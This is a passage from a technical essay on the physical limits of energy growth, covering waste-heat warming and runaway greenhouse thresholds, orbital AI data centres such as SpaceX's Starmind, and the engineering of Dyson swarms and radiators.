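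These masses are for a single installation, and the film lasts only one year. An economy that had stopped growing would therefore have to recycle almost all of its scarce elements or switch to durable silicon panels, which need no caesium or iodine. Material shortages would probably slow the growth of solar power well before they stopped it.

### How extra heat warms the planet

Nearly all the energy people use soon becomes heat, whether it drives a motor or runs a computer chip. By the Stefan–Boltzmann law, a warm body radiates

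F = σT⁴

where F is in watts per square metre, T is the temperature in kelvin and σ is 5.67 × 10⁻⁸. Earth absorbs 239 watts of sunlight per square metre and radiates about the same amount, according to Goldblatt and Watson (2012), in *The Runaway Greenhouse*. Putting 239 into the formula gives 255 K, or −18 °C. The surface is warmer, at 288 K, because greenhouse gases absorb much of the heat that it gives off.

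Suppose that people release another q watts per square metre. The planet warms until it radiates that much more, and if the greenhouse effect keeps its present strength, the surface warms by

ΔT = 288 × [(1 + q/239)^¼ − 1]

Earth's surface is 510 million square kilometres, so one watt per square metre over the whole planet is 510 terawatts. Present energy use averages 0.04 watts per square metre, enough to warm the surface by about a hundredth of a degree. Greenhouse gases from human activity currently have nearly seventy times that effect.

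If energy use grew a hundredfold and none of the energy came from sunlight already reaching Earth, the extra heat would be 3.9 watts per square metre, about the same as the effect of doubling the carbon dioxide in the air. The formula gives a warming of 1.2 °C, but it leaves out feedbacks. Warmer air holds more water vapour, which is itself a greenhouse gas, and melting ice exposes darker ground and sea. With feedbacks like these included, climate scientists' central estimate for doubled carbon dioxide is about 3 °C. A hundredfold rise in energy use should cause roughly the same warming, on top of whatever past emissions had caused.

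A thousandfold rise adds 39 watts per square metre, or 11 °C by the formula. Scaling up the response to carbon dioxide gives 30 °C, but simple multiplication is unreliable that far because there is a limit to how much heat a wet planet can radiate. Goldblatt and Watson explain that in a hot, steamy atmosphere, the heat that escapes to space comes from a high layer of air whose temperature depends on the properties of water vapour. Further warming at the surface adds vapour below that layer but doesn't warm the layer itself, so the planet keeps absorbing more energy than it emits. In this process, called a runaway greenhouse, the oceans evaporate and the surface heats to about 1,400 K before the balance returns.

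Calculations put the maximum heat Earth can radiate to space at 290 to 310 watts per square metre. *The Tidal Venus Phenomenon* (Kane and Miles, 2026) uses 295 for planets that tides heat from within, and adds this internal heat to the starlight, as one would add heat from power stations. With a limit of 295, Earth could radiate another 56 watts per square metre, or 1,400 times present energy use.

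Climate models that include clouds and winds differ on how much extra heat would start a runaway greenhouse effect. In *Increased insolation threshold for runaway greenhouse processes on Earth like planets*, Leconte and colleagues (2013) found that it begins when average sunlight rises 10 per cent, from 341 to about 375 watts per square metre. In other models it takes a rise of more than 21 per cent, according to *Revisiting the physical limits to economic growth* (Abbot and Malani, 2025). Allowing for the sunlight that Earth reflects, rises of 10 and 21 per cent equal 24 and 50 watts per square metre of added heat, or about 600 and 1,300 times present energy use. Using fusion to raise energy use a thousandfold might therefore boil the oceans, and would make much of the planet unliveable even if it did not.

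### Why the source matters

A solar panel takes energy from light that would mostly have warmed the ground. The electricity turns into heat somewhere else, but the planet gains heat only if the panel reflects less light than the surface it covers. Balbi and Lingam (2025), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, calculate that a perfectly black and perfectly efficient panel on a planet that reflects 30 per cent of its sunlight adds 0.3 watts of heat for each watt of useful power.

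Real panels do worse because they convert only part of the light they absorb. If Binder's film reflected 10 percentage points less light than the ground beneath it, each square metre would absorb an extra 20 watts and deliver 40 watts of electricity, adding half a watt of heat for each watt of electricity. Covering all the land this way would add nearly 6 watts per square metre averaged over the whole globe, more than a doubling of carbon dioxide would. The true figure is a little lower, because the air would have absorbed some of the reflected light. Deserts are the best sites for solar power, but they are also bright, so panels there would darken the surface more than panels on grassland.

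The speculative essay *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* (Zhu and Zhu, 2026) calls solar and wind power for computing "thermodynamically safe" because they only redirect heat that was already here. For solar power, this is true only when the panels are no darker than the ground they cover. Engineers might nearly avoid the extra heating from darker panels by making them reflect the wavelengths they cannot use, or by brightening other land.

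Fission and fusion add all of their heat to the planet, including the part that never becomes electricity. *Waste-Heat and Economic Growth in the Very Long Run* (Curtis and Lugauer, 2025) reports that a typical coal plant gives off two units of waste heat for each unit of electricity, and that nuclear plants are no more efficient. At that efficiency, generating and using only about 670 terawatts of electricity would produce the 2,000 terawatts of heat in the hundredfold case. Power beamed down from solar collectors in space also adds heat, because the light would otherwise have missed Earth. But most of the conversion losses would occur in orbit, so the same 2,000 terawatts of heat could come from using nearly 2,000 terawatts of electricity.

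### How soon growth would reach the limits

Balbi and Lingam studied how long a technological species could keep growing on a planet like Earth. They balance incoming light and waste heat against outgoing radiation, as in the formula above, and assume that all the energy used becomes extra heat and that the planet's reflectivity stays the same. In their model, energy use starts at about 0.7 terawatts, its level in 1800, and grows at a constant rate. They consider two dangerous thresholds: a rapid warming of 6 °C, which might cause a worldwide collapse of biodiversity, and 42 °C, at which the planet could begin to lose its water to space.

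Their main result is that growth in energy use of 1 per cent a year makes a planet uninhabitable within about 1,000 years. Their equations give roughly 970 years to the first point and 1,180 to the second. Starting from today's energy use instead of that of 1800, the times are 630 and 840 years. Feedbacks would shorten these times, but not by much. Tripling the warming from each watt would shorten them by about 110 years at this growth rate.

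Another of their results looks wrong. They put the highest rating a civilisation could reach on such a planet at 0.85 to 0.9 on Sagan's version of the Kardashev scale. A rating of 0.9 is one petawatt, which would add 2 watts per square metre and warm Earth by only 0.6 °C in their model. The 42 °C threshold corresponds to 88 petawatts, a rating of 1.09. This is probably a unit error, because their equation gives the published range if one enters starlight as a multiple of the sunlight Earth receives instead of in watts per square metre, as the equation requires.

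Faster growth in energy use reaches the same limits sooner. Murphy calculates in *Limits to economic growth* (2022) that at 2.3 per cent a year, the Earth's surface would reach the boiling point of water in just over 400 years. Abbot and Malani use the onset of a runaway greenhouse effect as the limit instead and get about 300 years.

Nachtrieb and Smith, of the MIT Sloan School of Business and Blue Origin, consider what happens if AI speeds up growth in energy demand. If demand grows at a rate r, it reaches a given limit after k/r years, where k is the natural logarithm of the limit divided by present demand. The table shows the times for three growth rates. The final limit comes when an expanding civilisation would have to travel faster than light to reach new stars fast enough to meet its demand.

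| Limit | k | Years at 1% | Years at 3% | Years at 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All sunlight reaching Earth | 9.1 | 910 | 300 | 61 |
| Earth's surface at 100 °C | 10.0 | 1,000 | 330 | 67 |
| Deuterium in the oceans used up | 19 to 22 | 1,930 | 680 | 147 |
| The whole output of the Sun | 30.6 | 3,060 | 1,020 | 204 |
| Expansion at the speed of light | 36 to 44 | 4,360 | 1,340 | 237 |

The 15 per cent is the recent annual growth rate of data centres' demand for electricity. Nachtrieb and Smith treat this demand as AI's and put it at only 1.5 per cent of the world's electricity in 2024, but the table applies the rate to all energy use from the start. If only data centres grew at 15 per cent, their energy use would reach the heat limit in a little over a century. Nachtrieb and Smith also run a simulation that separates AI from other demand, which grows at 2 per cent a year. In it, solar panels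 cover the planet's surface by about 2100, and the deuterium runs out in 2200. The simulation leaves out the climate, so demand for fusion power keeps rising for decades after the planet would have boiled.

*The Kelvin Limit* (DSHR's Blog, 2026) points out that 67 years is also too long a limit for living things, because people would die long before the surface reached 100 °C. The underlying calculation ignores the greenhouse effect and allows energy use to grow about 22,000-fold. If energy use grows by 15 per cent a year, it rises a hundredfold in 31 years, and a runaway greenhouse effect might begin after 43 to 48 years.

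Curtis and Lugauer add damage from waste heat to a standard model of economic growth. They find that in the long run, output can grow only as fast as the heat released per unit of output falls. This seems right for an economy confined to Earth, but their dates are much too early. In their model, waste heat warms the planet by 1 to 2 °C by 2100. If energy use grew from today's level at the 1.5 per cent a year they assume, its waste heat would warm the planet by less than a tenth of a degree by then.

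### Reflecting sunlight and shedding heat

Blocking some sunlight would make room for more waste heat. Offsetting the heat from a hundredfold rise in energy use would require blocking about 1.6 per cent of the sunlight Earth now absorbs, and a thousandfold rise would require blocking about a sixth. Reflective particles in the upper atmosphere or sunshades in space could do this in principle. Goldblatt and Watson, who were mostly considering the Sun's slow brightening over the next two billion years, doubt that either would last, because the particles soon fall out and the shades might need too much maintenance. But an economy with abundant robots could maintain a shade for as long as it wanted the extra energy.

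If the shade failed after a thousandfold rise in energy use, Earth would be in the range where a runaway greenhouse could start. Unlike carbon dioxide, which stays in the air for centuries, waste heat stops as soon as the power stations do, so operators would probably have time to shut them down before the oceans had warmed very far.

Shading also has a limit. A shade that blocked all sunlight would let people release 122 petawatts, about 6,100 times present energy use, without warming the planet, but it would kill nearly all plants. This limit is fewer than six doublings beyond the hundredfold case, so Abbot and Malani say that blocking sunlight only delays the problem for an economy whose energy use keeps growing exponentially.

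Engineers could also try to radiate more heat into space. Clear, dry air lets through much of the infrared light between about 8 and 13 micrometres, a range known as the atmospheric window. A radiator at 127 °C that emitted only in this range could send roughly 500 watts per square metre to space. Removing 2,000 terawatts would take at least 4 million square kilometres of these radiators, about the area of the European Union. Ten times as much heat would require more than a quarter of all land. Clouds and humidity block this light, so the radiators would work best in deserts, where they would compete with solar panels for land. They would also work less well as the planet warmed and the air became more humid.

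Moving industry off the planet avoids the limit, provided that people use the energy in space and don't send it back to Earth. Balbi and Lingam suggest spreading heat-producing activities through space or putting them on uninhabitable worlds. Zhu and Zhu point out that machines in space need large radiators, because a vacuum carries no heat away by contact, and that each launch adds some heat to Earth. A data centre has to run in orbit long enough to make up for the heat from its launch.

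### Two to four orders of magnitude

With fusion or fission, energy use on Earth could grow by about two orders of magnitude from today's 20 terawatts if people accepted roughly 3 °C of warming or shaded the planet slightly. Solar film on all land would allow growth of two and a half orders. Three orders would require either solar panels over the oceans as well as the land or a shade that blocked a sixth of the sunlight. Four orders would take slightly more than all the sunlight that reaches Earth. Growing by the remaining nine or ten orders, up to the Sun's full output, would require collecting the energy and using nearly all of it away from Earth.

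## Orbital data centres and small fractions of the Sun's output

Several companies plan to use solar power in space on a small scale. Their orbital data centres would be satellites with solar-powered AI chips, and only data would travel to and from the ground.

### Plans at the end of 2026

The largest plan is SpaceX's. In January 2026 the rocket company asked the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses satellites' use of radio, for permission to operate up to a million data-centre satellites. The FCC's *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX's Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026) quotes SpaceX describing the system as the "first step towards becoming a Kardashev II-level civilization". The FCC approved the plan on 25 November but deferred its decision on part of the application, according to EconoTimes' *FCC Conditionally Approves SpaceX Plan* (2026).

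SpaceX calls the system Starmind. Its satellites would orbit at altitudes of 500 to 1,002 kilometres (Szondy, 2026, *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation*). *FCC Approves Elon Musk's One Million Orbital Data Centers* (Smith, 2026) reports that the company must launch one satellite by November 2033, a tenth of the total by 2035, half by 2038 and the rest by 2040. It is less clear that SpaceX has to launch all of them, because Newsweek, in *FCC Approves 1 Million SpaceX Satellites as China AI Race Heats Up* (2026), found no such requirement in the authorisation.

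The first design, AI1, has 150 kilowatts of computing power and a liquid-cooled radiator, according to The News International's *SpaceX launches AI1 orbital satellite to power space data centers* (2026). A million of these satellites would draw 150 gigawatts, five to eight times what AI uses now. If their solar panels were 20 per cent efficient, they would intercept about one part in 500 trillion of the Sun's light.

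SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the draft prospectus for its stock-market flotation, sets a higher target of adding 100 gigawatts of computing power in orbit every year, using satellites that provide over 100 kilowatts per tonne. That means launching about a million tonnes a year, whereas SpaceX had launched about 7,400 tonnes in total by March 2026. At 150 kilowatts per satellite, the target would require 670,000 satellites a year, which would use up the licence in 18 months. Later satellites would have to be much more powerful, or SpaceX would need more licences.

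The plan depends on Starship, a reusable rocket designed to carry 100 tonnes to orbit and eventually 200. Launching a million tonnes a year would take 5,000 to 10,000 flights, or 14 to 27 a day. Starship had made 12 test flights by May 2026 and made another on 14 November, according to Neenan (2026), in *FCC Approves SpaceX to Launch 1 Million Orbital Data Centers*. SpaceX expects to deploy its first AI satellites as early as 2028, but warns investors that the timeline for reaching 100 gigawatts a year "may be difficult or impossible to determine".

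Smith counts nine companies with plans for orbital data centres, five of them American. Google announced Project Suncatcher in November 2025. Its satellites would carry Google's own AI chips and fly in close formation, and the company planned to launch two prototypes by early 2027. Starcloud, an American start-up, put a satellite with a single Nvidia H100 chip into orbit in November 2025. It has proposed a 5-gigawatt station with panels about 4 kilometres on each side. Newsweek reports that Chinese state media have described plans for an industrial-scale "Space Cloud" by 2030.

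### One megawatt in orbit

Suppose a satellite's chips draw one megawatt, nearly seven times as much as AI1. Sunlight near Earth delivers 1,361 watts per square metre, so a panel that faces the Sun and is 20 per cent efficient produces 272 watts per square metre. The satellite would need about 3,700 square metres of panels, a square 61 metres on each side. By the same calculation, AI1 needs 550 square metres, which fits easily within its reported dimensions of 70 by 20 metres (TechSpot, *Elon Musk reveals SpaceX's 230-foot-wide orbital AI data center satellite*, 2026).

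A satellite can stay in almost constant sunlight in a dawn–dusk orbit, which follows the line between day and night. Earth's slightly flattened shape makes the plane of the orbit turn once a year, so it keeps facing the Sun. The satellite therefore needs no large battery. At the licensed altitudes, it still passes through Earth's shadow for up to about 20 minutes per orbit during part of the year, and it could run on a small battery or pause its chips during those minutes.

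The satellite also has to radiate away a megawatt of heat. A flat radiator with two exposed faces needs an area of

A = P / (2εσT⁴)

where P is the heat in watts, T is the radiator's temperature in kelvin, σ is the Stefan–Boltzmann constant, and ε measures how well the surface radiates compared with a perfect emitter. A good coating has an ε of about 0.9. The table assumes that the radiator is edge-on to the Sun and ignores heat from Earth.

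| Radiator temperature | Heat radiated per square metre of panel (watts) | Panel area for 1 MW (square metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 °C | 750 | 1,330 |
| 60 °C | 1,250 | 800 |
| 100 °C | 1,980 | 510 |

Hotter radiators can be much smaller, but they have to stay cooler than the chips, which usually need to remain below about 100 °C. With radiators at 60 °C, the satellite needs 800 square metres of them, or nearly 900 after allowing for infrared from the Earth. The solar panels need no radiators because they lose heat from both faces and settle at about 40 °C.

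At SpaceX's target of 100 kilowatts per tonne, the whole satellite would weigh 10 tonnes. That is only 2.2 kilograms per square metre of solar panel and radiator, with the chips, structure and engines included. Space Insider's *Orbital AI Infrastructure* estimates that 1,000 GPUs, the processors that run most AI, could need more than 16 tonnes of hardware in orbit. If each GPU and its supporting equipment draw 1.6 kilowatts, this is close to SpaceX's target.

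### Cooling, cost and crowding

The calculation above shows that the radiator is less than a quarter of the size of the solar panels that the satellite needs anyway. This answers most of the objection, often made by sceptics, that the chips would overheat because a vacuum insulates, like the gap in a thermos flask. Cooling is still not easy, even though space is cold. The satellite has to pump liquid through hundreds of square metres of radiator for years with nobody to fix a leak, and a speck of debris could puncture a pipe. Larger stations need longer pipes, which favours many small satellites over one 5-gigawatt platform.

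Cost is a more serious problem. Space Insider estimates that launch on SpaceX's current Falcon 9 rocket costs about $74,000 per GPU, more than the price of most AI chips. If Starship meets SpaceX's long-term cost target, that would fall to about $1,600.

Even at SpaceX's target price, launching an orbital data centre would cancel most of its saving on electricity. SpaceX aims to cut the cost of reaching orbit by at least 99 per cent from a historical average of $18,500 per kilogram, which would bring it to $185 or less. At $185, a satellite that weighs 10 kilograms per kilowatt would cost $1,850 per kilowatt to launch. On the ground, running a one-kilowatt load for five years at 5 cents per kilowatt-hour costs about $2,200. The solar panels and radiator would add to the cost of the satellite. Google's engineers also named about $200 per kilogram as the price at which launch would cost roughly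 as much as a ground data centre's energy.

Cheap electricity may not matter much to AI companies. Casey Handmer, who runs the synthetic-fuel company Terraform Industries, told the podcaster Patel in *China is killing the US on energy* that electricity makes up only about a tenth of the cost of serving an AI model to users. He argues that AI companies could pay far more for power and still make money. If so, they might accept the expense of orbit to get power sooner. Connecting a large new data centre to the grid takes five to eight years in the United States and Europe, according to Space Insider.

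Data centres on the ground can also avoid the grid by building their own power stations, as Handmer expects the largest ones to do. There is plenty of sunny land for gigawatt-scale solar power. For now, an orbital data centre has to compete with one powered by a solar farm and batteries in a desert, and its main advantage would be that permission to build is easier to get.

Repairs would be impractical for most satellites. SpaceX plans to test chips thoroughly on the ground to catch early failures, and to move work to other satellites when chips fail in orbit. This seems workable for AI because operators already replace chips every few years as better ones appear.

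Crowding is harder to solve. The space lawyer Gregory Radisic told Newsweek that even a very small failure rate could leave thousands of dead satellites in orbit. If half a per cent of a million satellites failed, that would be 5,000. SpaceX's existing network of about 9,600 Starlink satellites already made more than 1,000 manoeuvres a day to avoid collisions in 2025. The American Astronomical Society objects that Starmind will harm observations of the sky. Smith reports that the FCC held in its ruling that effects on astronomy and the environment are outside its jurisdiction. If SpaceX renewed the fleet at a million tonnes a year, about a million tonnes of old satellites would also burn up in the atmosphere each year, dozens of times the mass of incoming natural meteoroids.

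### From a petawatt to a millionth of the Sun

The table scales up the one-megawatt satellite by multiplication, assuming the same 20 per cent efficiency and collectors at Earth's distance from the Sun. The first mass column uses SpaceX's target for complete computing satellites. The second covers only a bare solar film as light as Binder's, at 100 grams per square metre, so it gives a rough minimum.

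| Electricity delivered | Multiple of present energy use | Collector area (square km) | Mass of complete satellites (tonnes) | Mass of bare film (tonnes) | Power as a share of the Sun's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 petawatt | 50 | 3.7 million | 10 billion | 370 million | 1 part in 380 billion |
| 1 exawatt (1,000 petawatts) | 50,000 | 3.7 billion | 10 trillion | 370 billion | 1 part in 380 million |
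| 17 exawatts | 850,000 | 62 billion | 170 trillion | 6.2 trillion | 1 part in 22 million |
| 380 exawatts | 19 million | 1.4 trillion | 3,800 trillion | 140 trillion | 1 part in a million |

The collectors for a petawatt could just about fit in low Earth orbit. Seen from the Sun, they would fill a sixth of the ring around Earth between 500 and 1,002 kilometres up, which would make avoiding collisions extremely difficult. Collectors for an exawatt would need about 160 times the area of the whole ring. They could go into much higher orbits, but they would still warm the planet. If they were as far away as the Moon, roughly 300 terawatts of the heat and light they gave off would reach Earth, about 15 times humanity's present energy use. Beyond an exawatt or so, it makes more sense to put the collectors in orbit around the Sun, well away from Earth.

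### When to stop launching from Earth

Earth has plenty of raw material for these collectors, but lifting it takes a lot of energy. A Starship burns roughly 1,000 tonnes of methane per flight, or about 500 megajoules per kilogram of cargo if it carries 100 tonnes. At SpaceX's target weight, a satellite would take about two months to generate the energy used to launch it. Binder's ground-based solar power systems take between two days and a month to generate the energy used to build them, so launch alone would slow an economy trying to double its energy supply every few weeks.

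At this weight, a petawatt of satellites would need 100 million Starship flights, which would take 190 years at one launch a minute. The fuel for these flights would contain about eight times the energy that the world now uses in a year. An exawatt of satellites would need a thousand times as much fuel. If an economy launched them all within ten years, the fuel would release heat at about 800 times humanity's present rate of energy use, enough to risk a runaway greenhouse effect. Spreading the launches over a century would cut this to about 80 times the present rate, which would still warm the planet by two or three degrees.

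There is no single level of power at which an economy must switch to material from space. SpaceX expects to need the Moon quite early. Its prospectus links a lunar base to adding about a terawatt of computing every year, which would take 100,000 flights a year from Earth with 100-tonne cargoes. One of Elon Musk's share awards depends partly on orbital data centres that deliver 100 terawatts of computing a year, according to *SpaceX S-1 Filing* (2026). Launching that much from Earth would take 19 such flights a minute. Lighter satellites would help, and a more efficient launcher than a rocket might use about a tenth as much energy. An economy might therefore reach a petawatt with material from Earth, but it could hardly build an exawatt that way in a few decades, because of the heat from launching it.

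Escaping the Moon's gravity takes 2.8 megajoules per kilogram, compared with 63 for Earth's, and the Moon has no air to slow the cargo down. An electric catapult on the surface could throw cargo into space without burning fuel. A satellite that weighed 10 kilograms per kilowatt would take about eight hours to generate the energy used by a perfectly efficient catapult launch.

Lunar soil consists mostly of oxygen, silicon and metals such as aluminium and iron, so factories there could make silicon solar cells, glass and wiring. The soil contains very little carbon, which rules out Binder's plastic film unless the carbon comes from elsewhere. Some asteroids are rich in carbon and water, and a few are easier to reach from Earth than the Moon's surface is. Cargo from asteroids would usually take months or years to arrive, though, compared with about three days from the Moon. In an economy that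 doubled every 16 days, a three-day delay would raise the effective energy needed for materials by only 14 per cent.

Computer chips would probably come from Earth for longer, because they are light for their value and very hard to make, but production would have to grow enormously. SpaceX and its partners Tesla and Intel eventually aim to make one terawatt of computing hardware a year through their Terafab project. At that rate, a petawatt's worth would take 1,000 years. An economy that wanted the electricity for smelting or other industry would need fewer chips.

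The satellites would need little material by the standards of the solar system. Complete satellites for an exawatt would weigh about one and a half times as much as Eros, a near-Earth asteroid about 34 kilometres long that weighs nearly 7 trillion tonnes. For 17 exawatts, they would weigh as much as a layer of rock two metres deep over the whole Moon. For a millionth of the Sun's output, the layer would be about 40 metres deep, and its mass would be less than a six-hundredth of the asteroid belt's. Mining would have to move more rock than this, because not every element in it is useful.

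At least one bet has used 17 exawatts as its threshold for a Dyson sphere. That is a hundred times the sunlight that reaches Earth, but only one part in 22 million of the Sun's output. With panels that are 20 per cent efficient, the collectors would have to block about one part in 4.5 million of the Sun's light. The Sun's brightness varies by about one part in 1,000 over its 11-year cycle, so a distant astronomer would struggle to notice such a swarm.

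A full swarm built from the same satellites would have about ten times the Moon's mass. Dismantling all of Mercury would supply less than half of that, so capturing all the Sun's light would require much lighter collectors.

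## What capturing the whole output of the Sun would take

An economy that used 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, as much as the Sun gives off, would have to get rid of heat at the same rate. This is true of any source of energy, as Wright, Mullan and colleagues (2014) explain in *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies*. The economy could beam some power away as radio waves, but it would not be using that power itself. Storing the heat would not work for long. If Jupiter, which has 318 times Earth's mass, absorbed all of it, the planet would warm by roughly a degree a day.

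The Sun's output is about thirteen orders of magnitude greater than today's energy use of 20 terawatts. Growth of fourteen orders of magnitude would take the output of more than five Suns, so no swarm around the Sun could supply it.

### How large the radiators must be

By the Stefan–Boltzmann law, a surface at 300 K (27 °C) radiates at most 459 watts per square metre. Radiating the Sun's output at that temperature takes 8.3 × 10²³ square metres, about 1.6 billion times the surface of the Earth. A sphere with that area has a radius of

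R = √(L / 4πσT⁴) = 2.6 × 10¹¹ metres

where L is the power. This is 1.7 astronomical units (AU), an AU being Earth's average distance from the Sun.

The radiators don't have to form a sphere or surround the Sun. Thin panels can radiate from both faces, which halves the panel area needed, but panels packed close together mostly heat one another. A cloud of radiators can lose no more heat than a solid surface enclosing it would at the same temperature. Engineers could split the cloud into many smaller ones, but the surfaces enclosing them would still have to add up to 8.3 × 10²³ square metres.

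The area needed falls as the fourth power of the temperature, but hotter radiators make engines less efficient. An engine that takes in heat at one temperature and gives it off at a lower one can turn only part of it into useful work, and the closer the two temperatures are, the smaller that part is. Wright (2023), in *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors*, finds that the limit for a swarm around a star is

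η = 1 − T/T*

where T is the temperature of the radiators and T* that of the star's surface, about 5,770 K for the Sun. Wright also considers a stricter formula, 1 − √(T/T*), which describes engines that run for maximum power instead of maximum efficiency.

| Radiator temperature | Radius of sphere (AU) | Area (Earth surfaces) | Maximum efficiency | Efficiency at maximum power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
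| 300 K | 1.7 | 1.6 billion | 95% | 77% |
| 400 K | 0.96 | 510 million | 93% | 74% |
| 600 K | 0.43 | 100 million | 90% | 68% |
| 1,000 K | 0.15 | 13 million | 83% | 58% |
| 2,000 K | 0.04 | 820,000 | 65% | 41% |

Raising the temperature of the radiating surface from 300 K to 1,000 K cuts the area needed by a factor of about 120 and lowers the maximum efficiency by only 12 percentage points. Steelworks might tolerate that temperature, but today's computer chips and living things could not. Any structure that radiates as much power as the Sun from a cooler surface also needs a larger surface area than the Sun.

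### Fusion, black holes and other stars

The table shows how long other sources could supply 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts.

| Source | Time at the Sun's output |
|---|---|
| Deuterium in Earth's oceans | 12 hours |
| Deuterium in Jupiter | about 2,000 years |
| Ordinary hydrogen in Jupiter | about 75 million years |
| Jupiter's whole mass, fed to a black hole | about 1.4 billion years |
| Jupiter's whole mass, turned entirely into energy | 14 billion years |
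| The Sun | about 5 billion years |

Even Jupiter's deuterium would last only a couple of thousand years, and the other giant planets would add at most 40 per cent to that supply. To run for longer, fusion reactors would have to burn ordinary hydrogen, as the Sun does, and they would need about 600 million tonnes of it a second. Nobody knows how to build such a reactor. The reaction is so slow that even the Sun's centre produces less heat per cubic metre than a human body.

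If such reactors did exist, 75 million years would be long enough for almost any purpose. But they would still need radiators the size of a swarm, and they would not save much material, since a solar collector can act as its own radiator. A fusion economy with radiators at 1,000 K would need about the same area as a solar swarm at 0.15 AU. The advantages of fusion are that it could work far from the Sun and could exceed the Sun's output.

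Matter spiralling into a black hole heats up and typically radiates around a tenth of its mass as energy, compared with 0.7 per cent for hydrogen fusion. Matching the Sun's output this way would take about 42 million tonnes of matter a second. But the nearest known black hole is some 1,600 light-years away, and its users would have to surround it with collectors because the hot gas around a black hole shines in all directions. Wright's 2020 review lists studies of Dyson spheres around black holes, neutron stars and white dwarfs.

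A civilisation could avoid building a dense swarm around the Sun by collecting a millionth of the light from each of several million stars, which would give it as much power as the Sun emits. No single star would look much different, but the total collector area would be similar to that of a swarm around the Sun, and the power would be spread over hundreds of light-years. A civilisation that wanted all the power in one place, or within a few centuries, would have to use the Sun.

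Growing energy use by thirteen orders of magnitude would require radiators on the scale of a Dyson swarm, even if none of the energy came from sunlight. An economy that had to build those radiators might as well put them around the Sun and use them to collect its light.

### Diminishing returns and nested shells

In a complete swarm, the heat leaving the outside has to equal the light arriving on the inside. This fixes the temperature at

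T = T*√(R*/R)

where R* is the Sun's radius and R the distance of the collectors from its centre. At 1 AU the result is 394 K, or 121 °C. This is much hotter than a lone satellite's panels, because the sunward face of a collector in a full swarm looks across at other hot collectors instead of cold space.

Larger swarms are cooler and more efficient, but Wright finds that the gains soon become very small. Halving the wasted share of the light takes 16 times as much material. A builder with too little material to surround the star does best to place the collectors as close to the star as they can survive, because a collector at 0.1 AU receives 100 times as much light as one at 1 AU. A partial swarm would therefore probably be small and hot.

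Collectors also shade one another. If their orbits are random and their total area is τ times that of the sphere they occupy, they catch a fraction 1 − e^(−τ) of the light. Enough collectors to cover the sphere once would catch 63 per cent, and three times as many would catch 95 per cent.

Another proposal is to nest several shells, each running on the waste heat of the one inside it. The computer scientist Robert Bradbury called such a machine a Matrioshka brain, after Russian nesting dolls, and meant it for computing. Wright shows that the inner shells gain nothing if the computers work at the Landauer limit, the least energy that erasing a bit can take. That energy is proportional to temperature, so a shell that receives heat at one temperature and emits it at another computes at a rate proportional to the difference between 1/T for the two. For an inner shell at T₁ and an outer one at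 T₂, the total is

(1/T₁ − 1/T*) + (1/T₂ − 1/T₁) = 1/T₂ − 1/T*

The inner shell's temperature cancels out, so the shells together can do only as much computing as the outer shell could do alone. If the engines that power the computers are less efficient than the ideal, adding inner shells reduces the amount of computing.

Nesting does help with other uses of energy, including computers that work far above the Landauer limit. A single shell at 300 K can do work at a rate of up to 95 per cent of the Sun's output. Adding an inner shell at 1,000 K raises this to 153 per cent, for less than 1 per cent more area. The total can exceed 100 per cent because the same energy does work twice, at a lower temperature the second time. Wright calculates that five shells, the last at 10 K, could reach 356 per cent. But the outermost would have a radius of more than 1,500 AU, and the five together would do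 less than four times as much work as a single shell. All these limits assume optical devices that let light through in only one direction, so that the outer shells don't heat the inner ones.

### From Jupiter's mass to half of Ceres

Dyson imagined the sphere as a place to live as well as a power station. Jupiter's mass would make a layer two to three metres thick if it were spread over a sphere at twice the Earth's distance from the Sun, which is enough for homes and machinery. Taking Jupiter apart would use as much energy as the Sun gives off in 800 years.

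Later designs do little besides collect energy. In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) propose turning half of Mercury's mass into thin mirrors that focus light onto heat engines or solar cells. The mirrors would be spread over a sphere at Mercury's distance from the Sun. Overcoming Mercury's gravity to take the planet apart would require only as much energy as the Sun emits in 79 minutes. The table compares these designs with two lighter ones. The masses listed exclude engines, computers and cables for every design except Dyson's.

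| Design | Distance (AU) | Mass per square metre | Total mass (kg) | Comparable to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dyson's habitable layer | 2 | 2,000 kg | 2 × 10²⁷ | Jupiter |
| Armstrong and Sandberg's mirrors | 0.39 | 3.9 kg | 1.7 × 10²³ | half of Mercury |
| Film as light as Binder's | 1 | 100 g | 2.8 × 10²² | two-fifths of the Moon |
| Hovering mirrors | 1 | 1.5 g | 4.3 × 10²⁰ | half of the dwarf planet Ceres |

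The last row relies on the pressure of sunlight. A light enough mirror can hover above the Sun without orbiting it, because the light pushes it outwards as hard as gravity pulls it in. In *Stellar engines and Dyson bubbles can be stable*, McInnes (2026) gives the mass per square metre at which this happens:

m = L / (2πGMc)

where G is the gravitational constant, M the Sun's mass and c the speed of light. Distance doesn't appear in the formula, since light and gravity both weaken with the square of distance. For the same reason, nothing holds a lone mirror in place, and if the Sun brightened slightly it would drift away.

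McInnes finds that a dense cloud of mirrors can hold itself together. The inner mirrors shade the outer ones, so the push of the light falls off faster than gravity does. A mirror that drifts outwards falls back, and one that drifts inwards gets pushed out again. But because the outermost mirrors receive less push, they must weigh less. In a cloud that blocks 63 per cent of the light, they can weigh no more than about 0.6 grams per square metre, including any equipment they carry, and Binder's film is more than 150 times heavier than that.

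A design based on ordinary solar panels would be much heavier. *The photovoltaic Dyson sphere* (Peters, 2025) proposes a partial sphere 2.13 AU from the Sun, where silicon cells with a black coating would stay cool enough to work well. It would use 1.3 × 10²³ kilograms of silicon, two-fifths of Mercury's mass, and generate 1.56 × 10²⁵ watts, or 4 per cent of the Sun's output. That is still nearly five trillion times the world's present electricity use.

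### Taking Mercury apart

Armstrong and Sandberg wanted to show how easily a civilisation could send probes to every galaxy within reach. They calculated that the launches would need about six hours of the Sun's output, so they looked for a way to collect it. In their scheme, an initial square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury powers machines that launch rock into space to be made into new collectors. These collectors beam power back to Mercury to launch more rock.

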